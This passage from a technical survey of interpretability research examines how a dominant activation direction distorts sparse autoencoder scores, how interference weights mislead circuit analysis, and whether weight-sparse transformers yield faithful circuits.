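Gauthaman and colleagues found a reliable signal in directions ranked from first to about ten-thousandth. Over most of that range, the values from the real data were about ten times larger than the upper limits from the shuffled data. The signal variance fell steadily with rank $k$, roughly as $k^{-1.6}$ in one person and similarly in the others.

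They then compared brain responses between people, using 766 photographs that everyone had seen at least twice. Brains differ in their detailed layout, so the method first rotates one person's directions to match the other's. With this alignment, people shared signals over at least two orders of magnitude of rank, whereas matching brains by anatomy alone revealed only about ten shared directions. The small directions are therefore at least partly shared between people, though the share of signal specific to each person grew with rank.

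The exact shape of the curve is less certain. An earlier study found a similar pattern in the visual cortex of mice, but *The cortical critical power law balances energy and information in an optimal fashion* describes a reanalysis by Pospisil and Pillow in which two slopes fit the data better than one. In their fit, the decline is shallow over the first ten directions and steeper after that. The small directions still hold some signal, but estimates of how much depend on which fit is used.

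If the signal variance followed $k^{-1.6}$ up to rank 10,000, the first ten directions would hold about 82% of it and the first hundred about 96%, leaving about 4% for the other 9,900. In GPT-2, discarding a much smaller share of the variance tripled perplexity. Cross-validation shows that the small directions in the brain data respond reliably to what a person sees, but not whether the brain uses them or whether vision would suffer without them. Testing that would require removing them.

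## Judging sparse autoencoders when one direction dominates

Massive activations can put more than 95% of a model's activation variance along one direction, the first principal component (PC1). This distorts both of the usual scores for sparse autoencoders (SAEs).

One score is variance explained, which measures how accurately the SAE rebuilds the activations. The unexplained share is

$$U = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x-\hat{x}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x-\bar{x}\|^2}$$

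where $x$ is an activation vector, $\hat{x}$ is the SAE's version of it and $\bar{x}$ is the average. An SAE with $U = 0.01$ explains 99% of the variance.

The other score, ablation damage, ranks the features by importance. A researcher feeds the SAE's reconstruction of the activations into the rest of the model, sets one feature to zero and measures how much the loss rises.

### How a high score can hide a large error

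Suppose PC1 holds a share $w$ of the variance. The squared error along PC1 and the squared error at right angles to it add up to the total, so

$$U_{\text{total}} = w\,U_{\text{PC1}} + (1-w)\,U_{\text{rest}}$$

Training pushes an SAE to rebuild PC1 well, because an error there would be so large. In SAEs that Delisle and Tan trained on ten language models, PC1 accounted for less than 0.3% of the total error. Setting $U_{\text{PC1}}$ to zero gives

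$$U_{\text{rest}} \approx \frac{U_{\text{total}}}{1-w}$$

The error outside PC1 is therefore the reported error multiplied by the dominance factor, $1/(1-w)$. With $w = 0.99$ the factor is 100, so an SAE that misses a third of the variance outside PC1 has a reported error of only 0.33%. The formula matched the measured errors to within 0.2%.

| Model | Variance along PC1 | Reported as unexplained | Unexplained outside PC1 | Top 50 features that recur in another run | Same, after the correction described below |
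|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 99.9% | 0.04% | 33.0% | 6.0% | 99.5% |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.44% | 14.1% | 5.5% | 73.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.7% | 0.83% | 25.5% | 39.5% | 94.5% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 95.5% | 1.28% | 28.4% | 4.0% | 95.5% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 77.6% | 4.67% | 20.8% | 87.0% | 93.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 69.3% | 6.67% | 21.7% | 92.0% | 94.5% |

The Qwen SAE explains the most variance of any SAE in the table, 99.96%, but it also misses the largest share of the variance outside PC1, a third. The reported score is therefore useless for comparing SAEs across models. It still works for comparing two SAEs trained on the same layer of one model, because $w$ is the same for both.

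PC1 also carries little information about the text. Delisle and Tan trained classifiers on the activations to recognise properties such as the topic of a news story or the sentiment of a review. Average accuracy was 38% to 40% with PC1 alone and 79% to 86% with the full activations. Removing PC1 from the full activations barely changed accuracy.

The models still need PC1. Replacing it with its overall average raised the loss by 0.8 nats in GPT-2 and 5.9 nats in Qwen. Replacing it with its average at each token position raised GPT-2's loss by only 0.004 nats and left Llama's unchanged, but raised Qwen's by 1.9 nats. GPT-2 and Llama therefore need a PC1 value that depends on position and hardly at all on the words.

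### Why the top features change from run to run

In GPT-2, a second SAE trained from different random starting values rarely found the first SAE's most important features again, although one would expect features that matter a lot to the model to recur. Delisle and Tan counted a feature as recurring if the second SAE had a feature with a cosine of at least 0.7 to it. About 47 of the 50 most important features did not recur, compared with about 27 of 50 features picked at random.

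The reason is that an SAE can build one direction in many ways. Suppose an activation is 1,000 along PC1, which we call $v$, and zero in every other direction. One feature pointing along $v$ can rebuild it with a strength of 1,000. Two features tilted 60 degrees to either side of $v$ can do it just as well:

$$d_1 = 0.5\,v + 0.87\,u, \qquad d_2 = 0.5\,v - 0.87\,u$$

Here $u$ is any direction at right angles to $v$. If both features have a strength of 1,000, their parts along $v$ add up to 1,000, and their parts along $u$, about 870 and −870, cancel. A second run might settle on a $u$ at right angles to the first run's. The cosine between the two runs' features would then be only 0.25, too low to count as a match. The SAEs in this experiment had no penalty on the strength of their features, so training doesn't favor any one of these solutions.

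Removing $d_1$ reduces the SAE's output along $v$ to 500 and leaves −870 along $u$, where the original activation was zero. The model receives a large signal that it never produced, so the loss may rise sharply even if $u$ represents nothing in the model. Removing both features would eliminate the false signal, but also the rest of PC1.

Real SAEs spread PC1 over more features than this. Each model's SAE had 38 to 106 features partly aligned with PC1, which Delisle and Tan call tiles. Tiles made up about 1% of all features in use but 94% of GPT-2's top 50. They also use up the SAE's capacity. At tokens with massive activations, about 63 of the 64 active features in GPT-2, Pythia 1.4B and Qwen were tiles.

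To check whether broken cancellation causes the damage, the researchers split each top feature's contribution into a part along PC1 and a part outside it. They then removed only the outside part, which left the SAE's version of PC1 intact. In GPT-2, Pythia 160M, Pythia 1.4B and Qwen, this did 88% to 100% as much damage as removing the whole feature. The figure was 78% in Pythia 6.9B and 71% in Llama 3.1 8B.

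An ordinary feature with no connection to PC1 would also score near 100% on this test, as the top features in the Gemma models do. Better evidence of cancellation is the ratio of two quantities measured outside PC1: the sum of the squared sizes of the features' separate contributions, and the squared size of their combined contribution. Random sets of features gave ratios just under 1, which means almost no cancellation. Features unusually aligned with PC1 gave ratios of 1.9 in Gemma 2 9B and 457 in Qwen.

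Removing features together gives a different result from removing them one at a time. When the researchers removed Qwen's top 50 features one at a time, losing the parts along PC1 did 0.28 nats of damage in total, and losing the parts outside it did 5.07. When they removed all 50 at once, losing the parts along PC1 did 4.43 nats of damage, and losing the parts outside it did 1.98. Someone who tested only single removals might conclude that Qwen hardly uses PC1.

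The replacement value matters too. When the researchers replaced each active feature's strength with another of its usual nonzero values, 83% of GPT-2's top 50 features stayed in the top 50, compared with only 27.5% of Pythia 1.4B's, so setting features to zero is only part of the problem.

### Taking the dominant direction out

Delisle and Tan correct the problem by subtracting PC1 from the activations, training the SAE on what remains, and adding the original PC1 component back before the activations go to the next layer. They call this a bypass. The top features then recur much more often (last column of the table).

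The bypass also makes SAEs more accurate, though the gain is large only in Qwen, where the error outside PC1 fell by 34%. In the other models, that error fell by 1% to 5%. Replacing the real activations with the SAE's output also increased Qwen's loss by 44% less with the bypass, and the other models' loss by 1% to 11% less. The bypass uses one extra number per token, but most of the improvement in accuracy remained when the researchers removed one feature to compensate.

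The suggested fix for an existing SAE is to leave features with a squared cosine to PC1 of 0.01 or more out of the ranking. This excludes 1% to 4% of the features, and 77.5% to 96% of the new top 50 recur. The new top features matter much less individually. In GPT-2, removing one raises the loss by an average of 0.013 nats, compared with 0.097 for the original top 50. The original ranking therefore made GPT-2 look far more dependent on single features than it is.

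Penalising the total strength of the features also helps. In the example, the two tilted features need a combined strength of 2,000, while a single aligned feature needs 1,000, so a penalty favours the aligned one. Adding this penalty to GPT-2's SAEs raised the share of the top 50 features that recurred across runs from 6% to 95%, with almost no change in accuracy. But partly aligned features still made up 73% of the top 50. The penalty mostly made different runs produce the same partly aligned features, which the simple example doesn't predict.

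The problem is weak or absent in several situations:

- **Less dominant directions.** The top features in both Gemma 2 models were already stable. So were those in the last layer of Pythia 1.4B, where PC1 holds only 11% of the variance.
- **SAEs with a standard strength penalty.** In all eight models tested with this design, 95% to 100% of the top 50 recurred.
- **Data without first tokens.** Leaving these out reduces PC1's share from 97% to about 3% or 4% in GPT-2 and Llama. In Qwen it stays at 99.7%, because other tokens also have massive activations.
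- **Some published SAEs.** For the Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI GPT-2 collections, the median error outside PC1 was only 1.02 to 1.05 times the reported error. Their developers had normalised the activations or left out special tokens. For the newer Gemma Scope 2, the ratio was 2.1.

The bypass doesn't make SAE features stable in general. Across all features, only 44% to 68% recur in another run, with or without it.

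### The part an SAE fails to rebuild

Replacing the real activations with a standard SAE's output discards everything the SAE missed. In Delisle and Tan's tests, this raised the loss by 0.08 nats in GPT-2, 0.12 in Qwen and 0.24 in Pythia 6.9B, which correspond to perplexity increases of 8%, 12% and 27%. The loss increase in GPT-2 was about six times the increase from removing one of the corrected top 50 features.

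The part of an activation that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) fails to reconstruct can be partly predicted from the activation itself, so it isn't just random noise. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) used a linear map to predict this error for SAEs trained on Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. The map typically explained about half of the error's variance, with a range of 15% to 72%. Massive activations at the first token can't account for this result, because the study excluded the first 200 tokens of every text.

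If an SAE is missing whole directions, a linear map can predict the resulting error, and a larger SAE might learn those directions. The part of the error that a linear map cannot predict may be harder to remove. In the middle layers of the Gemma models, this part stayed roughly constant as the SAEs grew wider with a similar number of active features. Restoring either part recovered some of the model's lost performance, roughly in proportion to the size of that part, so the model uses both.

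Claflin (2026), in *Feature Integration Spaces*, used an SAE's own features to predict part of its error in a 3-billion-parameter model. This reduced the error by 23%, almost entirely through linear combinations of the features. Claflin also found that SAE errors changed the model's predictions about three times as much as random errors of the same size. But random errors may be too easy a comparison, because a model may be insensitive to most random directions. Engels and colleagues cite follow-up work in which the gap disappeared when SAE errors were instead compared with the difference between two real activations.

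Better reconstruction doesn't guarantee better features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested four types of sparse autoencoder (SAE) on artificial activations made from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Each type explained about 71% of the variance, but three found only 7% to 9% of the features, nearly all common ones, while the fourth found 43%. In a smaller artificial example, *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) shows that SAEs allowed too few active features can reconstruct activations with lower error than the true features would under the same limit, because the SAEs learn blends of several features.

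Variance explained is also a poor guide to how well an SAE captures a model's behaviour. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) compared six SAEs for one layer of Gemma 3 1B on three tasks and found almost no correlation (−0.11 to 0.03) between unexplained variance and errors in predicting the combined effect of several features. *ReSAE* (2026) describes SAEs that explain less variance than standard ones but preserve the model's loss better when they replace several layers at once.

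### Features that are active much of the time

SAEs are supposed to find features that are rarely active, but some of the features they learn are active on 10% to 50% of tokens. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* tests whether these dense features come from the model or from SAE training. The researchers removed the dense features' directions from Gemma 2 2B's activations and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE learned very few dense features. Removing the directions of an equal number of ordinary features didn't have this effect, so the dense signals were already in the activations.

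Some dense features have a clear role, such as tracking the position in a sentence or paragraph, or favouring next words that begin with a certain letter. Removing one pair made the model's predictions less spread out, which is evidence that the model uses that signal. Another pair reconstructs most of PC1. But the researchers explained fewer than half of the dense features, and they suspect that some are mixtures of rarer features.

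Many dense features come in pairs that point in opposite directions, and this pairing comes from the SAE. Most SAEs allow only positive strengths, so they need two features for a signal that can be positive or negative. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, worked out the best solution for a one-dimensional signal when the SAE has a weak penalty on total strength. In that solution, a signal gets one feature if it is active less than half the time and an opposite pair if it is active more often. The pairs disappear in SAEs that allow negative strengths. A pair is therefore one component of the model, even though the SAE uses two features for it.

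### Claims that a few features explain a behaviour

Editing one feature is sometimes enough to change a model's answer. Delisle and Tan tried to make models switch between "is" and "are" by copying feature strengths from a sentence with a different subject. They picked up to five features from the top 50. In Gemma 2 2B, copying one feature worked 64% of the time and copying five worked 65%. In Pythia 1.4B, five features from the uncorrected ranking never worked, but one from the ranking without tiles worked 32% of the time, so a search that started from the uncorrected ranking would have missed it.

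These edits left all the other features in place, along with the part of the activation that the SAE couldn't reconstruct. They show that changing one feature can change the verb, but the model's original choice of verb may depend on many others.

Tests of whether a few features are sufficient for a task can have the same gap. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) follows a common method that adds the SAE's error back at every layer, so that inserting the SAEs doesn't change the model's behavior. If the model still performs the task after a researcher removes all but a few features, the error may account for part of that performance. The researcher can conclude that those features are enough only if the model also performs the task without the original error.

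The number of features a behaviour depends on also varies with the SAE. Dorrell shows that an ideal SAE can't keep separate features for "dog" and "labrador" if "labrador" is active only when "dog" is. It has to divide dogs into categories that don't overlap, such as labradors and other dogs, and a wider SAE can divide them further. A behaviour that depends on five features in one SAE may depend on fifty in a wider SAE trained on the same model. Repeating the analysis with a different width and random seed would show how much the count depends on the SAE.

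## Testing the connections between features

Even if an SAE found exactly the right features, a researcher would still have to work out how they affect one another. The direct linear effect of one feature on another is called a virtual weight. Superposition makes many virtual weights misleading, including some large ones.

### Where interference weights come from

Let $d_i$ be the direction in which an earlier layer writes feature $i$, and $e_j$ the direction along which a later layer reads feature $j$. If $W$ is the product of the matrices between them, the virtual weight is

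$$V_{ji} = e_j^\top W d_i$$

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, explains that in superposition, other features' directions overlap with $d_i$ and $e_j$, so $V_{ji}$ includes an unwanted contribution from each of those features, in proportion to the overlap.

Suppose $W$ contains one useful connection of strength 1, from a "French text" feature to the token "le". If the directions for the "French text" feature and a "recipe" feature have a cosine similarity of 0.3, then the virtual weight from "recipe" to "le" is 0.3, even though connecting them does not reduce the training loss.

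Many small contributions of this kind can add up. Two random directions in 256 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/16, so a useful connection of strength 1 adds about 1/16 × 1/16, or 1/256, to the virtual weight between two unrelated features. If the signs of these contributions are random, 65,536 useful connections would give unrelated pairs a typical virtual weight of 1, equal to the strength of a useful connection.

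Olah and colleagues stress that these interference weights correctly describe how the network's features affect one another. One hypothesis is that they make a network vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to fool it. But they worsen the loss or leave it unchanged, so someone who wants to know what the network has learned would rather filter them out.

### Toy models with a known answer

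Olah and colleagues studied interference in the small network used earlier to explain superposition. The virtual weights from inputs to outputs are the entries of $U = W^\top W$. Since the network only has to copy each feature, the ideal $U$ has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. In the earlier example with five features in two dimensions, 5 virtual weights are useful and 20 are interference. Half of the interference weights are four fifths as large as the useful ones.

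The first experiment put 100 features into 20 dimensions, with each feature active 2% of the time. Only 100 of the 10,000 virtual weights were useful. In a second network trained from a different random start, the useful weights were again clearly positive, but the interference weights were unrelated to those in the first network.

Size is a fairly good guide in that network, but it can fail in language models. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, a 2023 study of a one-layer transformer, a feature for base64 (a way of writing data as text) had useful and interference weights of overlapping sizes. Olah and colleagues therefore built a harder toy model, which has to approximate

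$$y = \text{ReLU}(Ax + v)$$

Here $A$ is a random matrix whose entries are mostly zero and otherwise between 0 and 1, and every entry of $v$ is −0.1. The network has to pass 128 features through 16 dimensions. Some of the connections it should learn are small because $A$ contains small numbers, and some interference weights are larger than these, so no size threshold separates the two groups.

Olah and colleagues discuss two main definitions of interference. The first defines it as the difference between a virtual weight and the value that weight would have if the network didn't have to compress anything. The second counts a virtual weight as interference if removing it alone doesn't raise the loss. The two definitions can give different results. If compression has shrunk a useful weight from 0.8 to 0.6, the first gives −0.2 of interference, while the second counts the whole weight as useful.

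A network's weights aren't always a sum of useful parts and noise, although the first definition suggests they are. Suppose a network has to double two features that share one dimension and point in opposite directions. A single weight of 2 doubles both features, so it can't be split between them. Parameter decomposition writes the weights as a sum of parts, so it may have trouble with such cases.

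Both definitions take too much computation for a large model, because the number of virtual weights grows with the square of the number of features. Ten million features at each of two layers would have 100 trillion connections between them. Olah and colleagues tried scores that take less computation in the toy model, such as a weight's size, its average effect on the target feature, and how often it has any effect. The scores looked much more promising when judged by how much of the total benefit to the loss they recovered than by how many useful weights they found, because missing many tiny weights loses little of that benefit.

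Another drawback of scores that depend on activity is that they reflect the dataset as well as the network's weights. One such score raises the virtual weights between features that are often active together, and *Circuit Insights* (2025) notes that the adjusted weights can differ a lot from the originals and change with the dataset.

*Matryoshka attribution* (2026) instead learns a ranking of the weights. The paper tested this ranking on the harder toy model by keeping the top-ranked virtual weights, setting the rest to zero and measuring the loss at each cut-off. The pruned network reached a lower loss than the complete one, which shows that the interference weights were harmful as a group as well as individually. Other methods ranked the interference weights poorly.

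### A transformer written out as 331 million connections

In the toy models, the researchers chose the task, so they knew which connections the network should have. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson looked for interference in a transformer trained on English text and code, where they did not know the correct connections in advance. The transformer has one layer, a residual stream of 256 numbers per token and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. They left out normalisation so that every path through the model would be a fixed product of matrices.

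The 1,024 neurons in the model's MLP don't each stand for one thing, so the researchers replaced them with a transcoder that has 4,096 features. A transcoder resembles an SAE, but it predicts the MLP's output from its input. A correction term adds back whatever the transcoder misses, which keeps the predictions identical to the original model's. The scores described below don't cover that term. Multiplying out the matrices turns 2.9 million parameters into six families of virtual weights.

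| From | To | Virtual weights |
|---|---|---|
| Current token or position | Output token | 21 million |
| Current token or position | Feature | 21 million |
| Feature | Output token | 17 million |
| Earlier token or position, through attention | Output token | 84 million |
| Earlier token or position, through attention | Feature | 84 million |
| Current token or position | Attention score of an earlier one | 105 million |

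In one of the researchers' examples, the model has to predict the "E" that follows "IN" in the word ACETYLCHOLINE. Three paths contribute to the prediction, and each gives its highest score to a different wrong token: " Mrs" for the direct path from the input, "ely" for the attention path and "ATION" for the MLP path. The model predicts "E" because it is the only token that gets a fairly high score from all three.

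The largest virtual weight from "IN" to any output token is to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. A person reading the weights in order of size would therefore start with a misleading connection.

### Effectiveness and helpfulness

Turner, Wu and Batson score each virtual weight in two ways. Effectiveness is how much the weight changes the model's predictions, for better or worse. Helpfulness is how much the loss rises when they remove the weight, so a harmful weight has negative helpfulness.

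They estimate effectiveness with the Fisher metric, the same approximate measure of changed predictions that Xu used for the unembedding, averaged over text:

$$\text{effectiveness} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{Var}_p(a)\right]$$

Here $a$ lists the weight's contribution to every logit, and the variance gives each token a weight equal to its predicted probability $p$. For a virtual weight $w$ that points to a single output token with probability $p_j$, the formula becomes

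$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,w^2\,\mathbb{E}\left[s^2\,p_j(1-p_j)\right]$$

where $s$ is the activity of the source. Like the classical saliency of a weight, this is half the squared weight times a sensitivity. Suppose the source is active at strength 1. A weight of 2 to a token with a probability of 0.0001 scores 0.0002, while a weight of 0.5 to a token with a probability of 0.3 scores 0.026. The smaller weight is about 130 times more effective, because it affects a token that has a real chance of being chosen.

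For weights that point to an output token, helpfulness has an exact formula too. Removing the weight changes the loss at one position by

$$\Delta L = \ln\!\left(1 - p_j(1 - e^{-sw})\right) + s\,w\,[\,j \text{ comes next}\,]$$

The bracket is 1 if token $j$ is the next token and 0 otherwise. With $s = w = 1$ and $p_j = 0.2$, removing the weight lowers the loss by 0.135 nats when another token comes next and raises it by 0.865 nats when $j$ does. The weight therefore helps on average only if $j$ comes next more than 13.5% of the time.

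Since "utions" never follows "IN", the last term is always zero, and the weight does harm whenever it has an effect. The harm is small because other paths lower the probability of "utions". The weight's effectiveness is about a thousandth that of the most effective weights from "IN". Sorting by effectiveness instead of size puts "T" first and "E" second, and all the top tokens are plausible endings in capital letters.

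### When the largest connections are the useful ones

Sorting connections by size works well for some features, such as one in the same model that responds to Chinese text. Its largest positive weights connect to the full stop used in East Asian writing and to the bytes that begin Chinese characters, and its largest negative weights suppress fragments of European words. These connections are helpful, and sorting by effectiveness instead hardly changes the list.

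Another feature responds to the ends of words in French and other European languages, but its largest weights connect it to tokens in Arabic script, and these weights are ineffective or harmful. Sorting by effectiveness moves them down the list, though some other harmful weights stay near the top among helpful ones.

A third feature is active at line breaks in certain blocks of computer code. Its largest positive input weights come from positions in the text, but the attention path nearly cancels them at each position, so they are not evidence that the feature tracks position. The weight from the line-break token itself is small. Line breaks and other white space in code receive similar input through attention, and large negative weights from the other white-space tokens stop the feature from responding to anything except the line break. The direct path works mainly by inhibition, so someone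 looking only for what excites the feature would miss its role.

Across the model, helpful and harmful weights occur at every size. Their sizes also vary too little to be much use for sorting them. Among the weights from "IN" to output tokens, the median size is about a third of the largest, while the median effectiveness is 10,000 times lower than the maximum.

In a sample of 1,111 weights from all six families, those with low effectiveness had almost no effect on the loss. Helpful and harmful weights were mixed together in the middle of the range, and all those at the top were helpful. In each family, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. Training evidently gets the most influential connections right but leaves many of the weaker ones wrong. More of them may be wrong here than usual, because the loss was still falling when training stopped.

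Large interference weights persist most easily between features that never occur together, because they don't hurt performance there. Olah and colleagues saw signs of this in another toy model, where two groups of features were never active at the same time. Weights between the groups varied more than weights within a group, and some were very large and negative. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's commercial models, many virtual weights likewise join features that were never active together over millions of tokens.

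### How many connections are left

Turner, Wu and Batson then removed virtual weights in order, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on new text.

| Virtual weights removed | Left in the model | Rise in loss (nats) | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 182 million | 0.0001 | 0.01% |
| 70% | 99 million | 0.011 | 1.1% |
| 85% | 50 million | 0.070 | 7.3% |

Removing the smallest weights first did far more damage at every step. Keeping only the most effective 1% of weights, about as many as the original model has parameters, hurt performance badly.

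A better score might allow more pruning, so they also estimated how many weights are helpful. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, removing the weight raised the average loss for 47.6% of them and had no effect for 12.7%. The 47.6% figure means little by itself, because about half of a set of useless weights would also look helpful by chance. But tens of percent remain helpful even after excluding every weight whose effect might be zero.

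Most of these weights help very little. The researchers added up the helpfulness of all the helpful weights in the sample. They estimated that 2.43% of the model's virtual weights (about 8 million connections) provide 90% of the total, and 13.6% (about 45 million) provide 99%.

A model that guessed evenly among its 4,096 tokens would have a loss of 8.32 nats, and this one has a loss of 3.38, an improvement of 4.94. If the connections' contributions simply added up to that improvement, losing a tenth of it would raise the loss by 0.49 nats and perplexity by 64%. Losing a hundredth would raise the loss by 0.05 nats, close to the measured increase from pruning to 15%. The larger estimate is therefore fairer for preserving most of what the model can do. This is only a rough check, because the contributions don't actually add up this way.

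By either estimate, the model has more useful connections than parameters, so the researchers call it dense. They doubt that any other way of scoring the same connections would do much better, and they suspect that the problem is the choice of components.

Suppose 1,000 tokens that end a word each make 1,000 tokens that begin a word more likely. Connecting these tokens directly takes a million virtual weights, all of them helpful. Adding one component that represents "a word has just ended" reduces this to 2,000, with 1,000 going in and 1,000 coming out, so the same model could look sparse. Turner, Wu and Batson suggest grouping tokens in this way, by language or part of speech, but haven't found a set of components that works. Some of their transcoder's features also respond to several unrelated things, and the four attention heads probably do too. This adds connections that might be avoided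 if each component responded to only one thing.

Each virtual weight is a product of matrices that it shares with millions of others, so no edit to the original parameters would remove just one. All these removals therefore show which connections the rewritten model needs, but they aren't a way to repair the transformer.

### Training for few connections

Researchers can also train for sparse connections from the start instead of sorting them afterwards, as in a sparsely connected cross-layer transcoder. A cross-layer transcoder finds features at every layer of an existing model, and each feature can contribute to the MLP outputs of several later layers. The sparse version adds an on-off switch to every virtual weight between features. Training penalizes each switch that is on, so a feature ends up depending on a limited number of earlier features.

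An early trial on Pythia 70M, a six-layer model, gave mixed results. Many of the features and connections made sense, and reconstruction improved as the number of connections grew. But a typical feature in the run chosen for inspection still had about 100 connections, and most features had stopped responding to anything. The method took attention patterns from the original model, so it didn't simplify them. The choice of components was also a problem here. If the transcoder has separate features for elephants, lizards and cats, a later feature that responds to all animals needs a connection from each, even though a single "animal" feature would have been enough.

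Gao and colleagues go further by making the model itself sparse. To train these weight-sparse transformers, they keep only the largest weights in each matrix after every training step and set the rest to zero. The share they keep falls gradually over the first half of training. They also limit activations, so that about a quarter are nonzero at the places where layers read and write. Because a weight can matter in the finished model only if it was among the largest in its matrix, the training rule partly determines whether large or small weights carry task performance.

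To find the circuit for a task, they give every neuron and channel a switch and train the switches to keep the task loss low with as few components as possible. They did this for 20 small tasks, including the quotation-mark task described earlier, and aimed for a loss of 0.15 nats, or a probability of about 86% for the right answer.

Another task was to close a list with one bracket or two, depending on whether it sits inside another list. The circuit has three steps:

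1. Some channels detect opening brackets.
2. An attention head averages this signal over all the text so far, which gives a rough measure of nesting depth.
3. A second head checks whether the average is high enough to call for two brackets.

Gao and colleagues predicted mistakes the model would make because the circuit counts brackets with an average, which is unreliable. A long list should dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with only one bracket. Unmatched opening brackets in an earlier comment should have the opposite effect. Both predictions held for the complete model, and the first also held for ordinary dense models of similar ability. This is better evidence for the circuit than a low task loss, because the predictions were about behaviour that nobody had used to find the circuit.

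### What sparsity costs and what it buys

With the total number of parameters held fixed, making the weights sparser gives smaller circuits but a worse model. Adding parameters while holding the number of nonzero weights fixed improves both. The main obstacle is that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as a dense one of the same ability. This is partly because chips process sparse weights more slowly. An Nvidia H100 can do about 989 trillion operations per second on dense blocks of numbers, but only about 60 trillion on the irregular patterns of sparse weights. Gao and colleagues therefore don't expect sparse models to match the most capable models, and they found it hard to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable.

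They also tried to use a sparse model to explain a dense one by training the two together with maps, called bridges, between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and carried that change across the bridge, the dense model became much more likely to write the other mark. A similar edit, meant to make the model end a line with a colon, had a weaker effect.

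A circuit covers one task, but each of its weights may also serve other tasks. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) asked whether one short description could cover everything a weight does. They removed a weight, found the places in a large body of text where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short rule for recognising such places. They then restored the weight only where the rule applied. A rule counted as good if this recovered at least 75% of the lost performance and restoring the weight everywhere else recovered at most 25%. They repeated the test on ten new samples of text.

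| Model | Nonzero weights with a rule that held up |
|---|---|
| Sparse model from Gao and colleagues, trained on code | 15.0% |
| Sparse model trained on simple stories | 9.6% |
| Dense model trained on the same stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia 70M, dense | 0.4% |

The share of weights with such a rule depended on how important the weights were. In the sparse models, about a quarter of the weights whose removal raised the loss by at least 0.0001 nats had one. The dense models had hardly any weights that important. In one neuron that responds to numbers, separate input weights handled numbers with one, two and three digits. The rules could refer only to nearby tokens, so a weight with a more abstract role would have failed the test, and the true share may be higher. However, a rule specifies only when a weight matters, not what it does in those cases.

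### Readable circuits that describe the model wrongly

Pruning can find small circuits that may not reflect how the full model works. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, trained two-layer sparse transformers on simple stories and repeated the pruning method. The main result mostly held up. Circuits were smaller in the sparse models than in a dense one for two of the three tasks, and less consistently so for the third. The sparse models' circuits were also easy to interpret, and Drori then checked whether they matched what the full models were doing.

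One check applied pruning to a nonsense task. After a sentence opening such as "when leo went to the woods", the circuit had to predict "is" for male names and "when" for female names. Training on stories would not teach a model to do this, yet pruning found a circuit of about 30 components that was right more than 95% of the time. The real task, predicting "he" or "she", needed only about 10 components for a similar loss. That difference is somewhat reassuring, but if pruning can find a mechanism for a nonsense task, it can also find a false one for a real task.

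The circuit for "he" and "she" did leave something out. In the complete model, an attention head attended from the end of the sentence to the name. In the circuit, the same head attended equally to every token and still worked, because the only remaining components responded strongly to names and weakly to everything else. Other components changed meaning. One had negative values for female names in the circuit but positive values for male names in the complete model.

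The clearest failure came from a task with two names. After "when leo went to the shop, mia urged", the right word is "him", which matches the first name. Drori ran the search 100 times on sentences in which the two names had different genders, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the opposite gender to the second name. Of the 77 runs that reached the target loss, many produced circuits that used this shortcut, and those circuits almost always failed when both names had the same gender. The complete model got 81% of the same-gender sentences right, so it can't have been relying on the shortcut.

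Normalisation explains part of this, because it scales up the few components that pruning leaves. When Drori fixed the scaling at its original values, the circuits had to be much larger. They handled same-gender sentences better in one model but worse in another, so normalisation can't be the whole explanation.

These results are stronger evidence against the pruning method than against sparse training. Drori also set removed components to zero instead of their averages, because this usually gave smaller circuits. A commenter on the post was surprised, having generally found the opposite. In hindsight, Drori suspects that averages might have given more faithful but larger circuits, with around 100 components for a task as simple as choosing "he" or "she". Gao and colleagues used averages and also checked that deleting a circuit ruined performance on the task. But they acknowledge that their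 circuits fail a stricter test, in which every component outside the circuit takes random values from its normal range.

A second commenter, who works on parameter decomposition, had seen the same problem there. A search that is free to delete any components can delete groups that used to cancel one another, choosing them so that the right answer remains. The proposed remedy is the adversarial test described earlier, but with the optimiser required to make the same choice for a whole batch of examples so that it can't exploit random noise in each one.

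Another comparison also questions whether sparse training is needed to get small circuits. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, start from a finished dense model and approximate each weight matrix as a product of two sparse ones:

$$W \approx AB$$

Each column of $A$, with the matching row of $B$, forms a unit that reads from a few input dimensions and writes to a few output dimensions. The researchers replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 small this way and briefly retrained the nonzero entries. The resulting model had a loss of 3.44 nats, compared with 3.45 for a model with the same number of nonzero weights that they trained to be sparse from the start. Their method used 20.6 million tokens, less than 1% of the 2.9 billion used in sparse training.

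They then looked for circuits in both models. On two of four tasks, the circuits were about equally good. The other two tasks were completing the documentation of a Python function and naming who received a gift. On these, deleting the circuit from the sparsely trained model barely lowered its score or even raised it, so those circuits were evidently not necessary for the task.

This doesn't show that the circuits Gao and colleagues published would fail too. About 68% of the weights in the sparsely trained model in this comparison were zero, compared with 99.9% in Gao and colleagues' sparsest models. Yan and colleagues also chose each circuit's components using a first-order estimate of importance. Gao and colleagues tried a similar ranking and found that it gave much larger circuits than their trained switches did at every level of loss, so some of the failures may come from how the components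 were chosen.

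## Testing the weight changes made by fine-tuning

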